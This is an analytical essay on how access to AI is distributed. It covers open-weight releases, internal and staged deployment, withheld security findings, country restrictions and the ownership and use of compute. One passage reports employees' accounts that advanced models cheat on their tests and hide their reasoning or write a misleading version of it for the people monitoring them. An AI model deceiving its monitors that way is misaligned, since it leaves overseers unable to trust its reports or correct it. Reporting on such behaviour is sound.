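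The gap in ability between Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder is harder to measure, because Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed the tests in its Intelligence Index after scoring the first model and before scoring the second. Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the old index, and Muse Wonder scored 44 on the new one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash allows a rough comparison. It tied with Muse Spark Open on the old index, and an update of the DeepSeek model scored 33 on the new one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). If Muse Spark Open would also score about 33, it is about 11 points behind Muse Wonder. The gap could be larger, because the update may have improved the DeepSeek model.

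The delay was about two months, since Muse Spark 1.2 had been released with closed weights in August. Zuckerberg considers a model lead of that length very valuable.

Muse Spark Open also has a more restrictive licence than Glimmer. It is free for developers who adapt the model or put it in their own software, but larger companies that sell it as a hosted service need a separate agreement with Meta. Riley (2026) puts the revenue threshold at $20 million over 12 months in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert puts it at $20 million a month in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). Products built on the model must carry a label, and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

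Lambert adds that the terms also cover the model's outputs, so developers can't be sure they are allowed to train other models on them. This fits badly with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation, in which he wrote that people should be able to "learn from anything you can observe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but a large company's lawyers may be more cautious.

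Muse Spark Open is still good evidence for Zuckerberg's vision. Meta can't recall the weights, and it now sells access to its Muse models, so releasing one for free could cost it revenue in a way that Llama did not. But Meta limited the potential loss by restricting who can host the model and by not releasing its better models. It also gave up less because comparable Chinese models were already free.

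### OpenAI's two releases and Anthropic's refusal

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Both have Apache 2.0 licences. OpenAI said that the larger one performed about as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models. Two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model, but kept the weights closed. In October 2025 it added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a safety policy the user writes. It does not appear to have released the weights of any of its main GPT-5 or GPT-6 models.

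Before the August release, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk. This is a sensible way to test an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can attempt the same retraining. Testing the original model would mostly measure how well it refuses harmful requests.

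OpenAI's record is consistent with Altman's current promise of cheap access, which doesn't require anyone else to have the weights. The objection that users depend on OpenAI still largely stands, since gpt-oss-120b is a poor substitute for a model released a year later. Altman told reporters in Washington in 2026 that open source was an important part of the AI ecosystem, but OpenAI has contributed little to open source recently.

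Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model. Amodei nevertheless calls open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". When US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models, he opposed it for two reasons. The ban would apply to legitimate American businesses, so it would not stop terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be among them. The Chinese model he fears most might also never be made public, because its developer might train it in secret for the army and the security services.

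Instead of a ban, he wants chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation of American models, and his proposed safety tests. Open models would probably have a harder time passing those tests. Suppose two companies train identical models that could help someone make a virus more deadly. The company that keeps its model on its own servers might pass, because it can block dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. The other company wants to publish the weights, so it might fail, because it has to show that the model would be safe even after somebody removed its safeguards.

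This could eventually prevent companies from releasing the most capable models, even without a ban on open weights. It may still be the right policy, because a company can withdraw a closed model after a mistake. Amodei also thinks research may reduce the conflict, and he mentions work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training strategies, which might make open models safer. One such strategy keeps dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out of a release.

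Anthropic's refusal to release weights fits its vision, since a coalition can't keep models from adversaries if anyone can download them. But the refusal is weak evidence of Amodei's motives, because a company that only wanted to sell access to Claude would also keep the weights private.

### Chinese companies have released stronger models

In June 2026 the four leading open models in Artificial Analysis' index were all Chinese: GLM-5.2 at 51, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44, and Kimi K2.6 at 43. Muse Spark Open narrowed the gap between American and Chinese open models in October. It scored 39 on the version of the index then in use, behind Kimi K3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46 and GLM-5.3 at 45, according to 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than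 20 Chinese open models would beat the best Western one.

The models' ranking varies by task. Riley reports that Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test where Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. But Muse Spark Open beat every rival Meta listed on a test of finding and using the right software tools.

The best Chinese open models can compete with closed ones for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. They report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

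But open models are probably further behind the closed frontier than older tests suggested. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The new index relies more on private questions, which developers can't train their models to answer, and on long practical tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

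Even the 12-point figure understates how far open models trailed, because nobody could yet download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its developer, Moonshot, had promised to release the full weights by 4 November, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). Among models whose weights were already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led with 32 points each, 26 behind Claude.

Chinese companies have therefore done more than Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic to release capable models that other people can run themselves. This fits poorly with Amodei's division of the world, because his coalition would deny chips to the country whose companies share the most weights. If the policy worked, people everywhere might have worse open models. Amodei could reply that free weights are weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do with its strongest systems. Chinese companies can also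 stop sharing weights whenever they choose, as Meta did.

### The open letter of July 2026

The possible American ban on Chinese models prompted the open letter that Amodei answered. Microsoft organised the letter, titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and it had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They included Nvidia, Amazon, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed later, but Anthropic did not sign.

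The signatories argue that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If an economy relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique that lawmakers shouldn't confuse with theft.

Many of them would profit if open models did well. Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, and when one gets cheaper, people usually buy more of the other. AI models and computing power are complements, so a company that sells computing power benefits when models are free.

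| Signatory | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Companies that host open models need chips |
| Microsoft and Amazon | They rent out computers to run the models and become less dependent on a few developers |
| Meta | Free models hurt rivals that sell access more than a company that lives on advertising |
| Google | More customers for its cloud, though also more competition for its own models |
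| Y Combinator | The start-ups it funds pay less for AI |
| OpenAI | Little directly, but it avoids looking hostile to a popular cause |

Mowshowitz calls the letter cheap talk because the companies gave up nothing by signing it. He quotes people joking that Nvidia will surely now open its chip software and Microsoft will open Windows. His criticism shows that the letter is poor evidence of what the companies believe, but their argument about single points of failure is still good. Hugging Face needed an open model in July because the closed ones refused to help. Anthropic's absence from the letter is no better as evidence of sincerity, since free models compete directly with what it sells.

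### Can open models leave power with large firms?

Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness by itself does little to spread power in AI. A few companies still control the computing power, much of the data and the main ways to reach customers, and they also shape the software tools that everyone uses. If outsiders build on a company's model with its tools, the company can adopt their improvements for free. It can also use the word "open" to argue for lighter regulation.

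People can download the weights of Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell the computing power to run them. They can retrain the model with PyTorch, a toolkit Meta created and now shares through an independent foundation. A small firm that finds a better way to use the model may help Meta and the three cloud providers more than it helps itself.

The same companies have the chips and the customers whether models are open or closed, but closed models also keep the weights concentrated. Open weights don't make the translator in Lima equal to Meta, but they give her a choice of suppliers. Seven platforms offered Muse Spark Open on its first day. She can move between them and keep the same model, including any changes she has made to it, whereas leaving a closed provider means learning to work with a different model.

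Her bargaining power extends only to models that already exist. None of the seven platforms can make Meta release Muse Wonder, and few could afford to train an equivalent. When Meta stopped releasing successors to Llama, developers who wanted a better open model increasingly turned to Chinese ones. Competition between developers who release weights therefore protects her more than any single release does, but it lasts only while several of them can afford to train good models and choose to give them away.

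## Models kept inside the company or given to selected users

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still let everyone use the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The translator in Lima can't retrain such a model, but she can start using it on the same day as her competitors. She loses that same-day access under two other practices, internal deployment and staged access. In internal deployment, a developer uses a model for its own work and lets no outsider use it. In staged access, the developer gives access first, or only, to selected users such as security firms or governments.

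The gap between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use measures how concentrated the use of AI is. If there is no gap, the developer's staff can't do anything with AI that other people can't, even if the company closely guards the weights. But the few people with access to an internal model that can break into a bank's computers can do something nobody else can if no public model is able to do the same. The comparison should include public models from every company, because people lose little when one developer withholds a model if a rival already sells one as capable.

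### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

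Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in tests the model produced a working attack on its first attempt 83.1% of the time. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, expected other developers to catch up in 6 to 18 months.

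Anthropic then widened access in steps, with one interruption.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic and roughly 50 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after an order from the US government |
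| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same users as before the order |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and other models | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The gap in access therefore closed for most people nine weeks after the first announcement, but biologists still had to use the older model for much of their work.

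Releasing Fable so soon suggests that Anthropic wasn't using safety as an excuse to keep Mythos to itself. But the timing also shows how much discretion the company had in choosing the standard for release and deciding when it had met it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. A week later, Anthropic said its safeguards were strong enough. It may simply have finished the work that week, and outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards without finding one.

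About 200 organisations had access by early June, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Much of the benefit still reaches people without access, though. Anthropic estimated that an attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people, so repairing that partner's software protects far more people than the partner employs. For example, a water company in Peru that runs Windows gets Microsoft's repairs without using Mythos.

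Giving a model only to selected partners does less for software that a water company wrote itself, because no partner is likely to examine that software. Zuckerberg has a good point when he argues that giving everyone security tools is how to protect this "long tail of systems".

### Restrictions at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has also restricted access to its models' hacking abilities. In April, it was preparing a model similar to Mythos for a small set of companies in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Axios. In August, it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level and that it would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers,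 according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

This fits the exception for resilience that Altman made when he promised wide access. It was also costly, since OpenAI was preparing to go public and investors were watching how fast it grew.

It is unclear who can use Meta's Muse Wonder Full. If Meta limited it to partners, as it did with the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3, that would be staged access, even though Zuckerberg promises superintelligence for everyone. His essay sets no limit on how long Meta may use a model before releasing it to the public.

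### Models that only employees can use

The clearest example of internal deployment is Anthropic's Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company disclosed in August that its staff used the model heavily for coding, running AI agents and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it.

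Model 2 is weak evidence of hoarding. Anthropic noticed an improvement on many internal tasks, but it was smaller than the improvement from Mythos, and testing and serving a new model is expensive. A large gap between internal and released models that lasted for years would be much stronger evidence. But even the developer is finding such gaps hard to measure. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models.

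Mathematical results from autumn 2026 suggest that the gap has grown. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes both examples.

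Concentration is mild in mathematics because anyone can check a published proof and build on it, though the company's staff still choose which problems the model works on. A mathematician in Lagos who has spent ten years on a conjecture can read the model's proof once it is published, but she can't ask the model about the next conjecture.

More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Models that learn by trial and error get better at cheating on their tests as they become more capable. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others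 wanted to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But in their replies to Mills, the companies did not dispute that the gap exists. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage.

One idea under discussion is for the companies to keep the models and sell products based on them, in fields such as science and business. This would make Larkfield's six-month delay permanent. Suppose a developer used its model to design medicines and sold them to hospitals. Patients everywhere could gain, but the developer would decide which diseases to work on first.

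Keeping a dangerous model inside the company helps a great deal to prevent criminals from misusing it, but a model that nobody can control may be just as dangerous on the company's own computers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this, since one of the models involved was an internal prototype. Employees who think a model is uncontrollable therefore have a better argument for not training it than for keeping it internal.

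### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted access to some of their models' discoveries. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December 2026, they said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and would not publish their methods. Both companies were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks.

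They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. This makes secrecy easier to defend than it would have been for the flaws Mythos found, which programmers couldn't fix without being told where they were. A bank can replace its old encryption without knowing how to break it, so publishing the methods now would mostly help attackers.

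But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how serious the problem is. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the threat. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone to upgrade their encryption faster, while the government said in a separate statement that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The price of bitcoin plunged and the shares of security companies soared.

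*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. A small group therefore knew for months about something that would later move markets. This shows that insiders can gain from a model's discoveries even when they never sell access to the model, though it doesn't mean anyone traded on the information. The companies also had more time than a hospital or a bank to plan their own upgrades. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

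VandeHei reports that the government asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied. The joint statement defends the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and that American laboratories are not the only ones looking for them. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is now considering further rules, which could require security clearances for sensitive work and make it harder for commercial users to find weaknesses with AI. American clearances normally go only to citizens, so a clearance requirement would exclude many of the world's cryptographers.

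### Exclusions by country and ownership

Anthropic already excludes some customers because of where they or their owners are based. It doesn't offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. A Chinese retailer's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, can't use Claude even for customer service.

Amodei has said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. If so, this is good evidence that the company believes in his coalition, because a company that cared only about sales would have kept these customers. But some Chinese technology companies develop rival models, which weakens the evidence because Anthropic may also have wanted to cut off competitors. Ownership is a crude test of whether a customer is dangerous, although it is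 easier to check than intentions.

The US government's order in June was much broader. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

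Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

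The translator in Lima would have lost Fable for more than two weeks because of an order from Washington that had nothing to do with her. If she had downloaded an open model, she could have kept using it. The order is also awkward for Amodei's coalition, because it treated a Dutch engineer the same as a Chinese one. Coalition members would want some assurance that the United States would not cut them off whenever it was worried about a model.

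Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a clear and transparent process for doing so. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives similarly asked for rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access.

### Is it more dangerous to withhold or to release?

Zuckerberg says "the most dangerous scenario" is for leading AI laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He thinks this leads to a single superintelligence that no other system can check, whatever safety reasons the laboratories give.

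His objection is stronger against internal deployment than against staged access. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could all use Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was not alone in knowing what the model could do, and OpenAI was preparing a similar one. If several developers kept their best models to themselves, those models might still check one another, but everybody else would depend on the developers for protection.

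The companies that withhold models reply that defenders need time. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. People still had to verify each one, tell whoever maintained the software, and repair it, and this work had become the bottleneck. If, for example, the partners could repair 400 flaws a week, repairing 10,000 would take 25 weeks, and a public release after nine weeks would leave 6,400 unrepaired. Attackers would still have to find those flaws, but a powerful model would help them.

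Anthropic released Fable before all the repairs were finished, relying on safeguards to stop the public from using the model's hacking abilities. The delay therefore also gave it time to build those safeguards. Neither the repairs nor the safeguards would justify an indefinite delay. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. If that was right, each month in which only a few defenders had Mythos left everyone else with less of a head start.

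A developer that sincerely wants time for repairs could state in advance the conditions for releasing the model. It might publish a monthly count of serious unfixed flaws and promise to release the model once the count fell below a set level. Outsiders could then see whether the delay was still serving its purpose.

### Unfinished models for the government

Zuckerberg proposes instead that companies give the US government training checkpoints so that repairs can start early. The government would then also know what each company had built. If the proposal covered models that may never be released, such as Model 2, it would partly address his worry about laboratories that keep models for themselves.

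One technical difficulty is that a checkpoint is weaker than the finished model. Developers often improve a model's coding late in training, which also makes it better at hacking. Officials who tested a checkpoint in March might repair hundreds of software flaws and still miss the ones that the finished model could find in May. They would also have to report most of the flaws to private companies, because the government doesn't maintain Windows or run most hospitals. The result would resemble Project Glasswing, except that officials would choose who received help first.

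Officials may also prefer not to share a flaw. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks into other countries' systems, so it has a reason to keep some flaws secret and unrepaired. It kept one flaw in Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool around it. After the tool leaked in 2017, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

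Zuckerberg says his proposal would not cause an imbalance of power, but in the same essay Meta accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. If developers released new models often enough, the government would always be ahead of the public, as Larkfield was. If the tax authority had this early access, the café owner could never get AI as capable as the authority's, so Amodei's proposed right to equal AI would fail in every case.

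The government can also use early access to stop a model's release. VandeHei writes that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks it sensible. Zuckerberg wants early government access to speed up releases, and prefers close collaboration to "a rigid process and review timeline". But without a fixed process, a developer can't predict how long a review will take, and the public can't find out which models officials have stopped or why.

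Congress could keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk by limiting how long the government may use a model before the public can, and by requiring officials to report the flaws they find to whoever can fix them. It could also assign the testing to a civilian body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already receives some of the companies' warnings. That body would first need many more people with the skills of the NSA's staff.

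## Who owns the compute and who gets to use it

Even a developer that offers its model to everyone has a limited number of chips to run it on. How widely compute spreads depends on who owns the data centers, how many chips each developer reserves for research, and how it divides the rest among users. A company that rents all its chips could still use most of them to serve customers, while one that owns dozens of data centers could use them mainly to train its next model.

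### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta alone held roughly a tenth of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic instead rent virtually all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion for the whole year (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was minus $2.1 billion for the quarter.

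OpenAI had signed contracts for $730.4 billion of computing power by November 2026, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). About $300 billion of that will go to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI's total relies more on announcements and press reports than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI has no public filing. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). All the data centers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 totaled 1.9 gigawatts. In November, OpenAI added 457 megawatts for six years from TensorWave, a smaller company (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

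Anthropic's obligations are better documented because it had to describe them to investors before selling shares. The November version of its IPO filing puts its commitments at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). AIStockWire counts only contracts for AI computing power and gets $671.5 billion, so Anthropic and OpenAI are renting on a similar scale.

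Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Meta spent that much about every 30 hours in the third quarter.

### What a landlord can do

Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic warns in its filing that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete. If a shipment of chips were delayed in a year when both companies wanted to train a new model, Google would decide whose data center to finish first. If it chose its own, Anthropic might later win compensation but could not recover the lost months.

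Anthropic also rents compute from SpaceX, which competes with it through xAI. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. PitchBook (2026), written before Anthropic's filing came out, noted that either side could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice and estimated that moving the work elsewhere quickly would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could probably afford that if another provider had enough chips to rent.

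Compute owners also depend on the companies that rent from them. OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's contracts in AIStockWire's count, so Oracle would hurt itself badly by cutting OpenAI off. An owner's threat to cut off a customer is strongest when chips are scarce and another customer is waiting, and much weaker when data centers stand empty.

Anthropic also reduces the risk by spreading its work across several suppliers and types of chip. Under a newer plan, Anthropic Direct, partners with no competing AI models could supply more of its compute. The partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the equipment. Anthropic has committed to $125.2 billion in rent over five years under this plan, which will give it more control over the chips, though it will still be renting them.

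Long contracts also affect whether a developer can afford to withhold a model. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year at that rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue is growing and that the company has $131 billion on hand, so it isn't about to run out of money. But if Anthropic decided that its next model was too dangerous to sell, it would still have to make these payments. Amodei's vision depends on developers being willing to slow down, and these contracts make slowing down more expensive.

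Meta also rents some compute, but it depends less on outside owners because nobody else can take back the data centers it has built. This makes Meta more independent but doesn't distribute compute more widely, since its users own none of it. A translator in Lima, for example, rents from a company that may itself be renting from another, in which case she has no contract with the company that owns the chips.

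### Research or users

Owning chips is different from using them for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each developer was using at the end of 2025, measured in H100s, a common Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Compute in use | Range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100s | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100s | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
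| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million H100s | 0.61 to 1.64 million |

Meta as a whole owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s. If that was a tenth of the world's total, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's laboratory were together using about 17%. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Much of it goes to ranking posts, choosing advertisements or running models for other businesses. Ownership of compute is therefore more concentrated than its use by frontier developers, though the owners could shift a lot more of it to frontier AI.

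Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, about half of its total compute spending. Anthropic spends a larger share on research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and it estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Meta gives its laboratory about half of its AI compute and uses the rest for its main business, recommending content and advertisements. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how the laboratory divides its half between research and running models for users.

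A large research share isn't necessarily bad for users. If OpenAI had stopped all research and given the chips to its customers, they would have had about twice as much compute, but that would have been a one-time gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms. At that rate, research could make up for the compute users go without within a year, but only if the developer releases what it finds. If it keeps the results inside the company, users give up compute for advances they can't use.

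### Zuckerberg's "significant majority"

Zuckerberg expects competition to force every developer to put a lot of compute into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the essay Meta published, he says that Meta, other developers and cloud companies must build enough compute to stay competitive at this while "committing the significant majority towards people's individual goals".

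PPC Land points out that he never defines "significant majority" or says how anyone would verify it. It is also unclear what counts as serving people's goals. Suppose Meta divided its AI compute as follows. The first figure is close to Epoch AI's central estimate, and the others are invented.

| Use of Meta's AI compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Recommending posts and advertisements | 50% |
| Running personal agents and assistants for users | 25% |
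| Research directed by Meta's staff | 20% |
| Research directed by AI systems | 5% |

If only the agents count, Meta devotes 25% of its compute to people's goals and breaks the promise. The share rises to 75% if recommendations also count because people enjoy their feeds, and to 95% if Meta includes its researchers because they are people with goals. The narrowest count fits Zuckerberg's wording best, since he wrote about individual goals and elsewhere describes agents that serve their owners, while an advertisement mainly serves whoever paid for it.

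By that measure, the industry is probably some way from giving users a significant majority of its compute. OpenAI had at most about half its compute left for users in 2025, and Anthropic was using less than a third for customers in early 2026. Neither company has adopted Zuckerberg's promise, and he was describing a future with much more self-improving AI, so these figures aren't evidence of a broken promise. But they show how much the split would have to change to meet it.

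Outsiders could not check the promise today. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory gets between 33% and 80% of Meta's compute, a range its researchers call rough. With the size of the share this uncertain, nobody outside the company can say how the laboratory uses it. Inspecting the data centers would help only a little. Answering a user's question and writing practice problems for the next model require almost the same computation, so an inspector would need the company's records of what each job was for.

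Meta could make the promise testable by publishing those shares every quarter and letting an auditor see the records. Such a report is feasible, since Anthropic has already told investors roughly how it divides its compute spending. However, a split by cost is less precise than one by chip-hours.

The word "collectively" is another problem, because Zuckerberg applies the promise to the industry and not to each company. If three developers have equal compute, and two give 90% of it to users while the third gives 20%, together they give 67%. Most people would call that a significant majority, yet the third developer puts 80% of its compute into building its next model. A promise meant to prevent one system from getting too far ahead would need to bind each developer separately. It would also need to account for how well each developer uses its chips, since a self-improving system might get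 far more out of the same number.

### One person's share

Altman promises to put AI with "a lot of compute power" into everyone's hands. If the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI is leasing were used for universal basic compute, each person in the world would get 1.25 watts. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Nvidia's GB200 chips and the equipment around it draw about 2,090 watts, so roughly 1,670 people would share each chip. Each person could use a whole chip for 52 seconds a day, or 26 seconds if OpenAI kept half the compute for research.

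That would be enough for ordinary questions but not for an agent that works all day, since each person would need more than two months to accumulate an hour of one chip's time. The industry could build far more than ten gigawatts, but even ten such campuses would give each person less than nine minutes of chip time a day.

OpenAI's own researchers have much more compute than ordinary subscribers. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is about 3,600 times the daily price of a $20 monthly subscription, about 67 cents.

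The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. Outside developers pay list prices for each piece of text, but OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Subscribers can also use more AI than their fees cover. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money even on its $200 monthly plan because people used it so heavily. If a $20 subscriber used $200 of AI a month at list prices, the ratio would fall to 360. A researcher running agents at work is also better compared with another professional, whose employer may buy a lot of AI, than with someone looking for a recipe.

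Still, nobody could give everyone what the researcher has. At list prices, it would cost about $19 trillion a day and exceed the world's annual economic output within a week. If the cost of a given level of ability kept falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate it has, $2,400 of today's AI would cost 67 cents in a little over three years, though researchers would presumably be using something better by then.

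### Free versions, subscriptions and advertisements

ChatGPT and Claude both have free versions with usage limits. OpenAI and Anthropic also each sell a $20 monthly plan with higher limits and more expensive plans for heavy users. Meta's assistant is free, and Zuckerberg promises free versions of the personal agent too. Usage limits share scarce compute fairly equally among people on the same plan, since a banker and a student get the same allowance, but people on more expensive plans get more. In Peru, $20 was about 6% of the monthly minimum wage in 2025, so for many people the free version is the only realistic option.

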